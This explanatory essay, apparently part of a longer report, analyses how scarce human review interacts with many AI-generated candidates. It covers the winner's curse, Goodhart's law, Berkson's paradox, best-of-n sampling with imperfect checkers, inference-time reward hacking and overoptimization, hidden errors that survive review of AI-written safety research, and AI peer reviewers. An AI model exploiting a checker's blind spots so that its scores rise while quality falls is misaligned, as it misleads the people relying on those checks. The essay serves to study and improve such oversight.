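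M/√(1 + n/100).

Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2021) derived this formula in *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* for any decision maker who must divide limited time among many options. The formula gives these results.

| Candidates read | Hours for each | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.84 |
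| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 4.76 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10.75 | 0.98 |

The quality of the top-scoring candidate peaks when there are about 50 candidates and then falls, because the reviewers know too little about each one to recognise the best. The winning score keeps rising, so a team that tracked only scores would think its AI system was producing better and better ideas.

Reviewers who receive 1,000 candidates would do better to pick 50 at random and discard the rest unread. They would then get 1.84 rather than 0.98, the same result as if the AI system had produced only 50. Increasing their reading time to 200 hours would let them reach about 2.05 by reading about 85 candidates. Spending two hours on each of the 1,000 candidates would take 2,000 hours and raise the result to 2.65.

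The other 950 become useful if an automated screen can help the reviewers decide which 50 to read. Suppose the screen scores all 1,000, and its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality. If the reviewers spend their 100 hours on its top 50, the winner's expected quality rises to about 2.4. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives about 2.0. But the screen has to measure something related to quality, and polish may no longer be related to it.

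These numbers depend on several assumptions. One is that reviewers decide how to divide their time before they start reading, in which case Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote found that an even split works best. Real readers can skim first and return to whatever looks promising. If they spend half their time skimming 200 candidates and the other half on the 20 most promising, they get about 2.2. Skimming all 1,000 first gives about 2.1, so adding candidates eventually hurts here too, though far less than before.

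In the model, each hour is also as informative as the last. In practice, more time doesn't remove errors that come from the reviewer's taste or from a gap in their knowledge. If such errors added a permanent variance of 1 to every score, the best number of candidates to read would rise to about 85, but the winner's expected quality would fall to 1.45. But a candidate may take an hour just to understand, which favours reading fewer. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote found that the best number is five when the total time is too short to judge even one candidate well.

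The extra candidates in this example come from the same pool as the rest. An AI system that produces better candidates, rather than more of them, helps regardless of the reading budget. If average quality rises by 1, the winner's quality also rises by 1.

### When a few candidates are far better than the rest

In some fields a few ideas are worth more than all the others combined, and a bell curve rarely produces values that extreme. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a quality of 32 and the rest have a quality of zero. The variance of quality is still about 1. The error in a six-minute read has a standard deviation of about 3, so a reviewer would easily notice a 32. Reviewers who skim 1,000 candidates have a 63% chance of finding at least one such idea, while those who read 50 carefully have a 5% chance. In this case the extra candidates are very valuable, and skimming works better than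 careful reading.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied this choice for companies that test website changes on some of their users. With a fixed number of users, a company can run a few large tests or many small ones. The better option depends on how heavy the tails of the distribution of the changes' values are, meaning how common extreme values are. Under their main assumptions, many small tests are better if extreme successes are common enough to make the average cube of a change's value infinite, and a few large tests are better otherwise. They estimated from about 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing that the tails were well above the threshold for many small tests. They concluded that Bing's tests were larger than necessary and that it should test more ideas, including some that its staff had been screening out beforehand.

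The company in their model adopts every change that looks beneficial, whereas the reviewers above choose one winner. More importantly, human reviewers can make very large errors, which are rare at Bing because it averages its measurements over millions of users. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worthless but so convincing that a reviewer who skims it gives it a score of 32, and the others vary in quality as before. Reviewers who skimmed 1,000 candidates would then choose a worthless one 63% of the time.

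Mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops working well once people aim for it, supports this distinction. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, choosing ever higher scores raises expected quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are much more common, as in a power law, scores and quality can be negatively correlated. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large errors go together with low quality, choosing the highest scores drives expected quality to its minimum.

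Giving many AI-generated research ideas a quick read is therefore worthwhile only if the value of the best ideas is more extreme than the mistakes reviewers make about the most impressive ones. Language models are good at writing impressive text, so copying Bing's approach would be risky without a check that catches convincing mistakes.

### The errors that survive review

Reviewers miss hidden errors more often than visible ones, so hidden errors make up a larger share of those left after review. Suppose an AI-written program contains 90 visible errors and 10 hidden ones. A reviewer who catches 95% of the visible errors and 20% of the hidden ones leaves 4.5 visible errors and 8 hidden ones on average. The hidden share rises from 10% to 64%.

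The review was worth doing because it removed seven-eighths of the errors, but it removed only a fifth of the hidden ones. Someone who checks the result by looking for visible errors would find one-twentieth as many as before, and might wrongly conclude that the program is 20 times safer. If a second review of the same kind missed errors independently of the first, it would leave about 0.2 visible errors and 6.4 hidden ones. If the second reviewer overlooks hidden errors for the same reasons as the first, more than 6.4 will remain.

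The reviewer's own records make hidden errors look rare, because 85.5 of the 87.5 errors caught were visible. A team that used those records to decide what to look for next would hardly look for hidden errors. This is especially worrying when people review AI-written safety research, because a missed flaw there can weaken the checks on other systems.

The hidden errors may also multiply if developers train the AI system on work that passed review. Avestimehr and colleagues show that developers can limit this by pulling the system back toward a fixed starting point in every round of training, but that doesn't help reviewers see the errors.

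### Judging reviewers by what they accepted

Reviewers usually want more than one quality in a candidate, and this can make accepted work misleading in another way. McElreath's textbook chapter *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* starts from the common impression that the most newsworthy scientific studies are the least trustworthy. McElreath explains that this pattern can appear even if newsworthiness and trustworthiness are unrelated, as long as reviewers select studies for both.

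A blog post, *Haunted DAGSs* (2023), simulates the example with 200 research proposals. Each gets independent random scores for newsworthiness and trustworthiness, and the 20 with the highest totals are accepted. The expected correlation between the two scores is zero in the full pool and about −0.71 among the top tenth. A proposal with little newsworthiness gets in only if it is extremely trustworthy, while a very newsworthy one can get in with much less trustworthiness, so newsworthiness seems to come at the expense of trustworthiness among the accepted proposals.

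Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946). It has misled people in practice. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* recalls a medical professor who concluded from autopsies that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. It also describes a demonstration that the same pattern could arise among the dead even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living, because the diseases carried different risks of death.

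The apparent trade-off becomes stronger as selection gets stricter. In the proposal example, the correlation is −0.47 if reviewers accept half of the pool, −0.71 if they accept a tenth and −0.82 if they accept a hundredth. If AI floods a journal with submissions and the journal keeps publishing the same number of papers, its novel papers may therefore start to look less rigorous relative to its other papers, even if novelty and rigour remain unrelated among submissions.

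The same effect can make good reviewers look bad. Suppose two reviewers score every paper, and each score is the paper's quality plus an independent error that varies as much as quality does. Their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across all submissions. If the journal accepts the 10% of papers with the highest combined scores, the correlation among accepted papers is about −0.33. An editor who looked only at those papers would think the reviewers contradicted each other, although both were giving useful information about quality.

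Judging reviewers fairly requires knowing what happened to the work they rejected. This is harder for patches than for papers, because nobody else is likely to merge a patch that a project rejects. The project's maintainers would have to set aside some of the rejected patches and examine them again.

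## How far can best-of-n sampling go with an imperfect checker?

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n independent answers and an automated checker picks the one with the highest score, with no need to retrain the model. A person then reads one answer instead of n, which saves a lot of evaluation capacity if the checker is good. But the checker's scores are also subject to the winner's curse, meaning that the top score tends to overstate the answer's quality, and the reader never sees the rejected answers.

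Selection makes some answers more common than they are in the base model, which is the model without any selection. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, work out how many times more often best-of-n returns it than the base model writes it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n it is at most

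log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from giving each possible answer a rank u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. All n sampled answers rank below u with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n is nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the base model to return an answer of rank u. If no two answers tie, averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers best-of-n returns gives exactly the formula. Ties can only make the divergence smaller.

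With natural logarithms, the limit is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows slowly, and sampling n answers makes no answer more than n times as common as before. But this protection is weaker than it sounds. If the base model writes the highest-scoring possible answer once in 1,000 tries, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

### Ten answers or a thousand

With a perfect checker, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one answer is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which can only rise with n.

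Across a set of problems, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct rises more slowly with n than the model's average success rate suggests, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gets 27% of its attempts right on 128 competition mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

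A fallible checker can do much worse. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.8, 69% are wrong and score 0.4, and the last 1% are wrong but score 1.0. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if none of the n answers is of the overrated kind (probability 0.99ⁿ), except when all of them are ordinary wrong answers (probability 0.69ⁿ). The chance of success is therefore

0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

| Answers | Success with a perfect checker | Success with this checker | Winner's average score |
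|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 97% | 88% | 0.81 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 37% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | 1.00 |

The best number of answers to sample here is ten. Beyond that, each extra answer mainly adds another chance of drawing one that the checker overrates, even though the winning score keeps rising.

This checker is excellent by an ordinary test, scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one 69 times out of 70. Making the overrated answers ten times rarer helps, but mostly by delaying the drop in success. Success then peaks at 98% with about 16 answers and falls to 37% at 1,000 answers rather than at 100.

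Many checkers, such as test suites, give only a pass or a fail. Suppose the system picks at random among the answers that pass, and gives no answer if none does. Let t and f be the checker's true-positive and false-positive rates, and let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the share of answers that pass. Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a correct answer is

(pt/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor, the predictive value of a pass, doesn't depend on n, while the second, the chance that at least one answer passes, approaches 1 as n grows. With the first section's checker, which passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a base rate of 20%, the chance of success is 18% with one answer, 75% with ten and never more than 82%. So on a single problem, extra samples can't make a pass-or-fail checker's choice worse, as they can with a scoring checker, but the gains soon become small.

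### Weak models and strong models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one fixed reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained other reward models on its preferences. As the trained models chose among more answers, their own scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but the fixed model's scores rose at first and then fell. Since no person rated those answers, the experiment shows how far one reward model's scores can diverge from another's.

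Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied pass-or-fail checkers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Models wrote short programs for two benchmarks. The benchmarks' ordinary unit tests served as the checker, and a much fuller set of tests then showed which of the passing programs were correct. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, a program that passed was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

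Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm that a wrong program does. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computing. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. When it was smaller, the best number depended heavily on the model, and some models could usefully make many more attempts.

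Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass, and reports what looks like the opposite finding. On one of the same benchmarks, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

Suppose the weak model gets 10% of its programs right, GPT-4o gets 90% right, and every correct program passes the tests. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. A reviewer who switches to GPT-4o will therefore see fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of the wrong ones it writes.

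The tests in this comparison are fixed, but a team can adjust the pass mark of a checker that gives scores. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the reward models. After Iyengar reset the marks so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true of only nine, about what chance would produce. Teams should therefore remeasure a checker's errors whenever they change the model it checks.

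### Answers that take many attempts

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt mathematics problems repeatedly and kept the solutions that passed an automatic checker, to train the model on them. Human experts then re-examined a sample of the passing solutions. They judged 28% to be false positives when the model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges given the same task found fewer false positives, ranging from less than half to slightly more than half as many, depending on the judge and the group.

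Later passes are more often false positives because the problems that need many attempts are mostly hard ones. Few of the model's solutions to these problems are correct, so a pass is weaker evidence that a solution is right. On any given problem, the eighth attempt is no worse than the first. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where the easy tasks passed early and false positives made up more of the remaining passes.

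A system that keeps sampling until something passes makes most of its attempts on problems where a pass is the weakest evidence of a correct solution. Rao and colleagues deliberately worsened this effect by replacing the correct final answer with 0 for a fifth of their training problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the model produced a solution matching the false answer 28% of the time, compared with 4% with two attempts.

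But after four rounds of training on this corrupted data, the model that had made two attempts per problem reached 12.7% accuracy, while the one that had made 16 reached 19.1%, apparently because two attempts yielded too few good examples. Rao and colleagues reached 20.4% with two attempts followed by a repair step, in which the model sees its failed solution and the listed answer and tries to fix the reasoning. A separate check then discards repairs whose reasoning doesn't lead to that answer. The repair step needs an answer key, so it can help train a model but can't choose an answer to a new question.

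### Where the curve turns

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true quality starts to fall. Beyond it, sampling more answers keeps raising the checker's score but makes the chosen answer worse, which is a form of reward hacking.

They find the threshold by working out which answers the system returns more often as n increases. A slightly larger n makes it return answers from about the top 1/n of scores more often, and all others less often. At n = 100, for example, only about the top 1% are returned more often. True quality stops rising when these answers are, on a weighted average, no better than the rest. Finding this point requires true quality ratings for a sample of answers as well as the checker's scores.

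Khalaf and colleagues also present a proof that, as n grows, true quality either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. In the example with three types of answer, suppose that one in a hundred of the overrated answers were instead correct and scored 1.1. Success would rise to 88% at n = 10, fall to below 6% at n = 500, and then climb to more than 99% at n = 50,000, changing direction twice.

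*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful version. It proves that the best-of-n curve can't change direction more often than quality does as one moves from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest. If quality rises with score and then falls near the top, the curve has at most one peak, so a team that raises n step by step can stop at the first decline. Without that assumption, the first decline might be temporary.

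Khalaf and colleagues used reward models in all their experiments. In the more realistic one, they used small reward models to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and measured "true" quality with a reward model trained on human preferences. With several of the small models, quality rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. In a synthetic test, the researchers reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5% of answers. From roughly 50 answers onward, choosing at random with better odds for higher scores gave about 10% higher expected quality than always taking the top score.

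### A contest between the best and the worst

Best-of-n picks a correct answer when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this condition to sort checkers into four phases. With two answers, success depends on whether a random correct answer usually outscores a random wrong one, but with very many answers, it depends only on the highest scores.

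| | Correct answers dominate the extreme scores | Wrong answers dominate the extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers usually score higher | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers usually score higher | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers are more spread out, the wrong ones start lower and climb faster. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of answers at which they catch up:

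n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The research proposals in the previous section kept improving with n because the checker's errors were equally large for good and bad proposals. Here the errors differ in size, and best-of-n fails even with normal distributions. Gui and colleagues prove a related result: if a checker's errors vary most for the worst answers, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random.

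The formula is very sensitive to the gap between the means. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 3,000 if the means differ by 2 and about 650 if they differ by 1.8. A 10% error in that gap therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than four. Even with the exact gap, n* only approximates the best stopping point.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on learned reward models, using mathematics and programming problems with known correct answers. They had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but the scores of wrong answers were more spread out, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall in most cases. Yet accuracy over the whole collection was still rising at n = 8,192. With one reward model, it rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. Accuracy may often start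 to fall only after more answers than people would use, and real scores follow bell curves only loosely. For most users of best-of-n on problems like these, wasted computing is probably a bigger concern than falling accuracy.

### What the top scores can reveal

To tell whether a checker is one of the bad ones, Gui and colleagues propose looking at its tail calibration, which compares how often the top-scoring answers are correct with how often all answers are. Average measures can miss a problem among the top-scoring answers, which best-of-n draws on heavily. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of possible scores almost half the time.

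They applied this to 13 reward models on five benchmarks, with 32 answers per question, and judged correctness by known answers or tests. In six of the 65 pairings of model and benchmark, the answers the reward model ranked in the top eighth were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved the same benchmark of short Python programs. One of these reward models did best with two answers and lost 6 percentage points by 32. Three others made results worse from the second answer on, and by 32 answers they did 8 to 17 points worse than picking at random. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so even a large reward model can make results worse.

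Tail calibration predicted very well where limiting n would help, but the ordinary measure, how often a checker ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, did about as well. Unlike that measure, tail calibration also shows which values of n are at risk. It requires labelled answers, and it can't assess values of n larger than the number of answers collected per question. For example, if one answer in 10,000 is wrong but has the highest score, best-of-32 almost never picks it, while best-of-10,000 picks it 63% of the time.

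The cause of a poor result can also be hard to identify. When Gui and colleagues showed one reward model only the answers to mathematics problems, without the questions, accuracy peaked when the model chose among four answers and then fell by 6 points. The clear decline disappeared when they kept the usual conversation format and masked the question, so the change of format may have caused it, rather than the missing questions.

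### Stopping early and penalising the unfamiliar

The simplest remedy is to use fewer answers. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled questions to set a limit on the number of answers for each pairing, then tested it on the other half. The limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six bad pairings, but by an average of 0.85 points across all 65, since most checkers had no problem to fix. Choosing an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, did nearly as well.

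Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop sampling that needs no labels. After at least 32 answers, the system fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of answers so far. Across four reward models, this saved 21% to 32% of the computing at n = 8,192 and changed overall accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 points.

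In the cases where accuracy really fell, the rule reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With one reward model, accuracy in these cases fell from 16% at n = 32 to 5% at n = 8,192, or to 9% with the rule. Stopping at n = 32 everywhere would have kept the 16% but given up the six points that the same reward model gained over the whole collection by sampling further.

Yu and colleagues keep sampling but lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge reliably, so the system subtracts a penalty that grows with the prediction error. This adds about as much computation as scoring the answer. They tested the method with one small language model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed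 reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), counting an answer as right if it matched the known correct answer.

| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, best n | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Score only, n = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score with penalty, n = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only, n = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty adds between 1.6 and 9.6 points at n = 512. But compared with the best n without a penalty, it gains only 1.8 points on GSM8K and does worse on the other two benchmarks. This is a demanding comparison, because finding the best n requires labels. In the last row, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked better on the two harder benchmarks than any use of the model's scores, which suggests that those scores were making the choice of answers worse.

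Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, and they think this was because it ignored the required format. Penalising unfamiliar answers is attractive for routine questions with a standard form of answer, but it looks like a bad way to search for new research ideas, where the best candidate may well be unusual.

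### Another answer or another check?

The remaining option is to put less effort into writing answers and more into checking them. Suppose writing an answer takes one unit of effort and each check takes another. As before, 20% of answers are correct, and a check passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The system could check each answer once, or it could give those that pass a second, independent check and accept only those that pass both. The second method takes an average of 2.22 units per answer rather than 2, so the same total effort produces slightly fewer answers.

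| Budget | Success with one check | Success with two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 43% (3 answers) | 30% (2 answers) |
| 20 units | 75% (10 answers) | 79% (9 answers) |
| 100 units | 82% (50 answers) | 99% (45 answers) |

With a small compute budget, the main risk is that no correct answer passes, so the system should generate more answers. With a large budget, false positives set the limit, and only better checking can raise it. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both passed exactly the same wrong answers, the limit would stay at 82% despite the extra computing.

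Iyengar's measurements show both situations. The comparison was between one check by a language model picked at random from eight and a majority vote over nine such checks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points when choosing among 4 answers and by 4.8 points when choosing among 64. On MATH-500, it changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers there were each accepted by at least six of the eight models, so the vote usually accepted them too.

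The nine calls also use computing that could have produced more answers. When each call took as much computing as writing an answer, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best split of the budget between answers and checks on GPQA, and always making one scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH-500, one call per answer was within 0.1 points of the best split. A method that plans the split after estimating the checker's errors from a labelled trial came within 0.1 points of the best on both benchmarks. In Iyengar's other tests, the method's best version stayed within about 0.7 points of the best split, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one test.

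A check can do harm when there are few answers to choose from. On a benchmark of real software faults, an AI agent fixed 32.5% with a single attempt and no checker. Discarding patches that a checker rated below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The planner used no checker for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The benchmark gives no credit for withholding a bad patch, so a maintainer who would rather have no patch than a broken one should use a stricter check with fewer attempts than the planner did.

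These gains come from benchmarks that already have answer keys or full test suites, so the trial needed no new labelling. Iyengar typically used between 8 and 64 labelled answers per task, on half of the tasks. For 100 tasks of a new kind, labelling 32 answers on each of 50 tasks would take 1,600 judgements. If each judgement took an expert an hour, as reviewing a patch did for the team in the first section, five reviewers working eight hours a day would need 40 days to measure the checker before they could rely on it.

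## Can AI reviewers supply the missing capacity?

Testing an automated checker takes a lot of expert time, but a good one can then judge far more candidates than people could. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can match expert reviewers. The study used papers sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. It included all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews.

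These reviews are a high standard for comparison. Specialists chose the reviewers, who could earn another paid assignment by doing good work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for an AI and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It made each comparison twice, with the order of the reviews swapped, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both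 times.

The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors, who didn't know which review was which, preferred the AI's in 26 of 30 judgements. An audit of the reviews' claims about the papers marked 5.5% of assessments wrong for the AI reviews written without tools (57 of 1,039) and 15.9% for the human reviews (152 of 956).

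Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, points out that the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, or had the human reviews rewritten in an AI's style. This suggests that the AI judge, GPT-5.5, wasn't simply favoring AI writing, though it might still value the same kinds of criticism that Claude produces.

The editors are a better check on that, but they had not read the papers, so they could tell which review looked more helpful but not whether its criticisms were right. They also seem to have judged the same ten pairs, in which case their 30 judgements cover only ten papers. Erz (2026) adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects.

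The error audit is harder to dismiss, because it counted a claim as wrong only when the paper contained evidence against it. A correct comment can still be trivial, but the results are good evidence that AI comments on quantitative social science are at least as useful as a well-paid expert's.

### Other comparisons

The largest trial took place at the AI conference AAAI-26. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. Authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors (*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, 2026). Authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones (Li, *Is AI review better than human review?*, 2026). But they ranked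 poor judgement of the big picture as the AI's main weakness, followed by nitpicking and verbosity.

King and Worthington cite two 2026 journal comparisons of AI and human reviews, with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were written by AI. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria. The results may differ partly because the first comparison was based on the reviews' content and the second on editors' ratings.

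Ratings of AI reviews seem to depend on who does the judging. Li looked at about 20 studies and found that many used AI judges, while only a handful asked authors or reviewers. In one of that handful, authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors may favour whichever review means less work for them, but they also know the paper best.

The CMU Paper Reviewer project, at Carnegie Mellon University, had scientists judge each review comment. At the level of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. By comparison, an AI exactly as good as each of three human reviewers would come first only about a quarter of the time.

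Length explains part of AI reviewers' advantage in some studies. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than another human reviewer did, but the difference largely disappeared after adjusting for length. King and Worthington's result held after a similar adjustment, but they measured which review a judge preferred, not how many human concerns it covered.

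### Useful comments and reliable decisions

An author can act on the good comments in a review and ignore the rest. Someone working through a review queue also has to decide what to accept, and a wrong acceptance does damage unless somebody else catches it. King and Worthington did not test acceptance decisions, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal.

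*Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI scores with human scores and actual decisions for 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer than a human reviewer's to the average score from the paper's other reviewers (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match). But a reviewer who gave every paper a middling score could do well on this measure without telling good papers from bad.

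Comparing Claude's scores with actual decisions is more informative. Claude scored a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 71% of the time. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, and Claude's scores for accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width. If Claude accepted the quarter it scored highest, the conference would also have accepted about 45% of those papers. With random choices, the figure would be 25%. The second committees at NeurIPS also accepted about half of the papers that the first committees accepted.

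By this rough comparison, the AI's decisions are nearly as consistent with one committee's as a second committee's would be. That is impressive for a single automated review, but it means the AI shares much of peer review's inconsistency. The agreement may also overstate how well the AI judges papers. A detector classified 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, so some of the agreement may be between one AI and another. An AI that responds to the same superficial features as human reviewers would also agree with them without being right.

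Shen et al. (2026) tested open-source models and found their decisions too inaccurate for independent review, though useful for triage. Stronger models may well do better.

| Study | What it measured | Comments or decisions |
|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Judges' preferences and incorrect claims | Comments |
| AAAI-26 | Authors' and committee members' ratings | Comments |
| *BMJ Open* comparison | Detail and variety of points | Comments |
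| Cardiology comparison | Editors' ratings on seven criteria | Comments |
| CMU | Scientists' ratings of each comment | Comments |
| *Style over Substance?* | Match with scores and acceptances | Decisions |
| Shen et al. | Accuracy of decisions | Decisions |

The case for AI reviewers is therefore much stronger for writing comments than for making decisions. Even for comments, journals can't always use them. Elsevier, a large publisher, bars its reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, and medical journals often prohibit reviewers from using AI because manuscripts are confidential.

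### Nine judges that count as two

If one AI reviewer is about as reliable as a person, an obvious next step is to combine the verdicts of several. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose n judges score a candidate. Each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of r. The variance of the sum of the errors includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

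σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges who would provide the same information:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges count as nine if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. At r = 0.48, they count as 9/4.84, or about 1.9. Adding more judges never raises the effective number above 1/r.

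| Average correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.48 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlations between the errors of nine language models from seven developers. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. For pairs whose correct answer was "contradiction", the correlation was 0.48.

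Kohli also ran the panel on three other tasks and estimated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the models had erred independently.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single model | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

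The panel beat its best member only on the first task, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. But a team can't know which model is best without answers that people have already checked.

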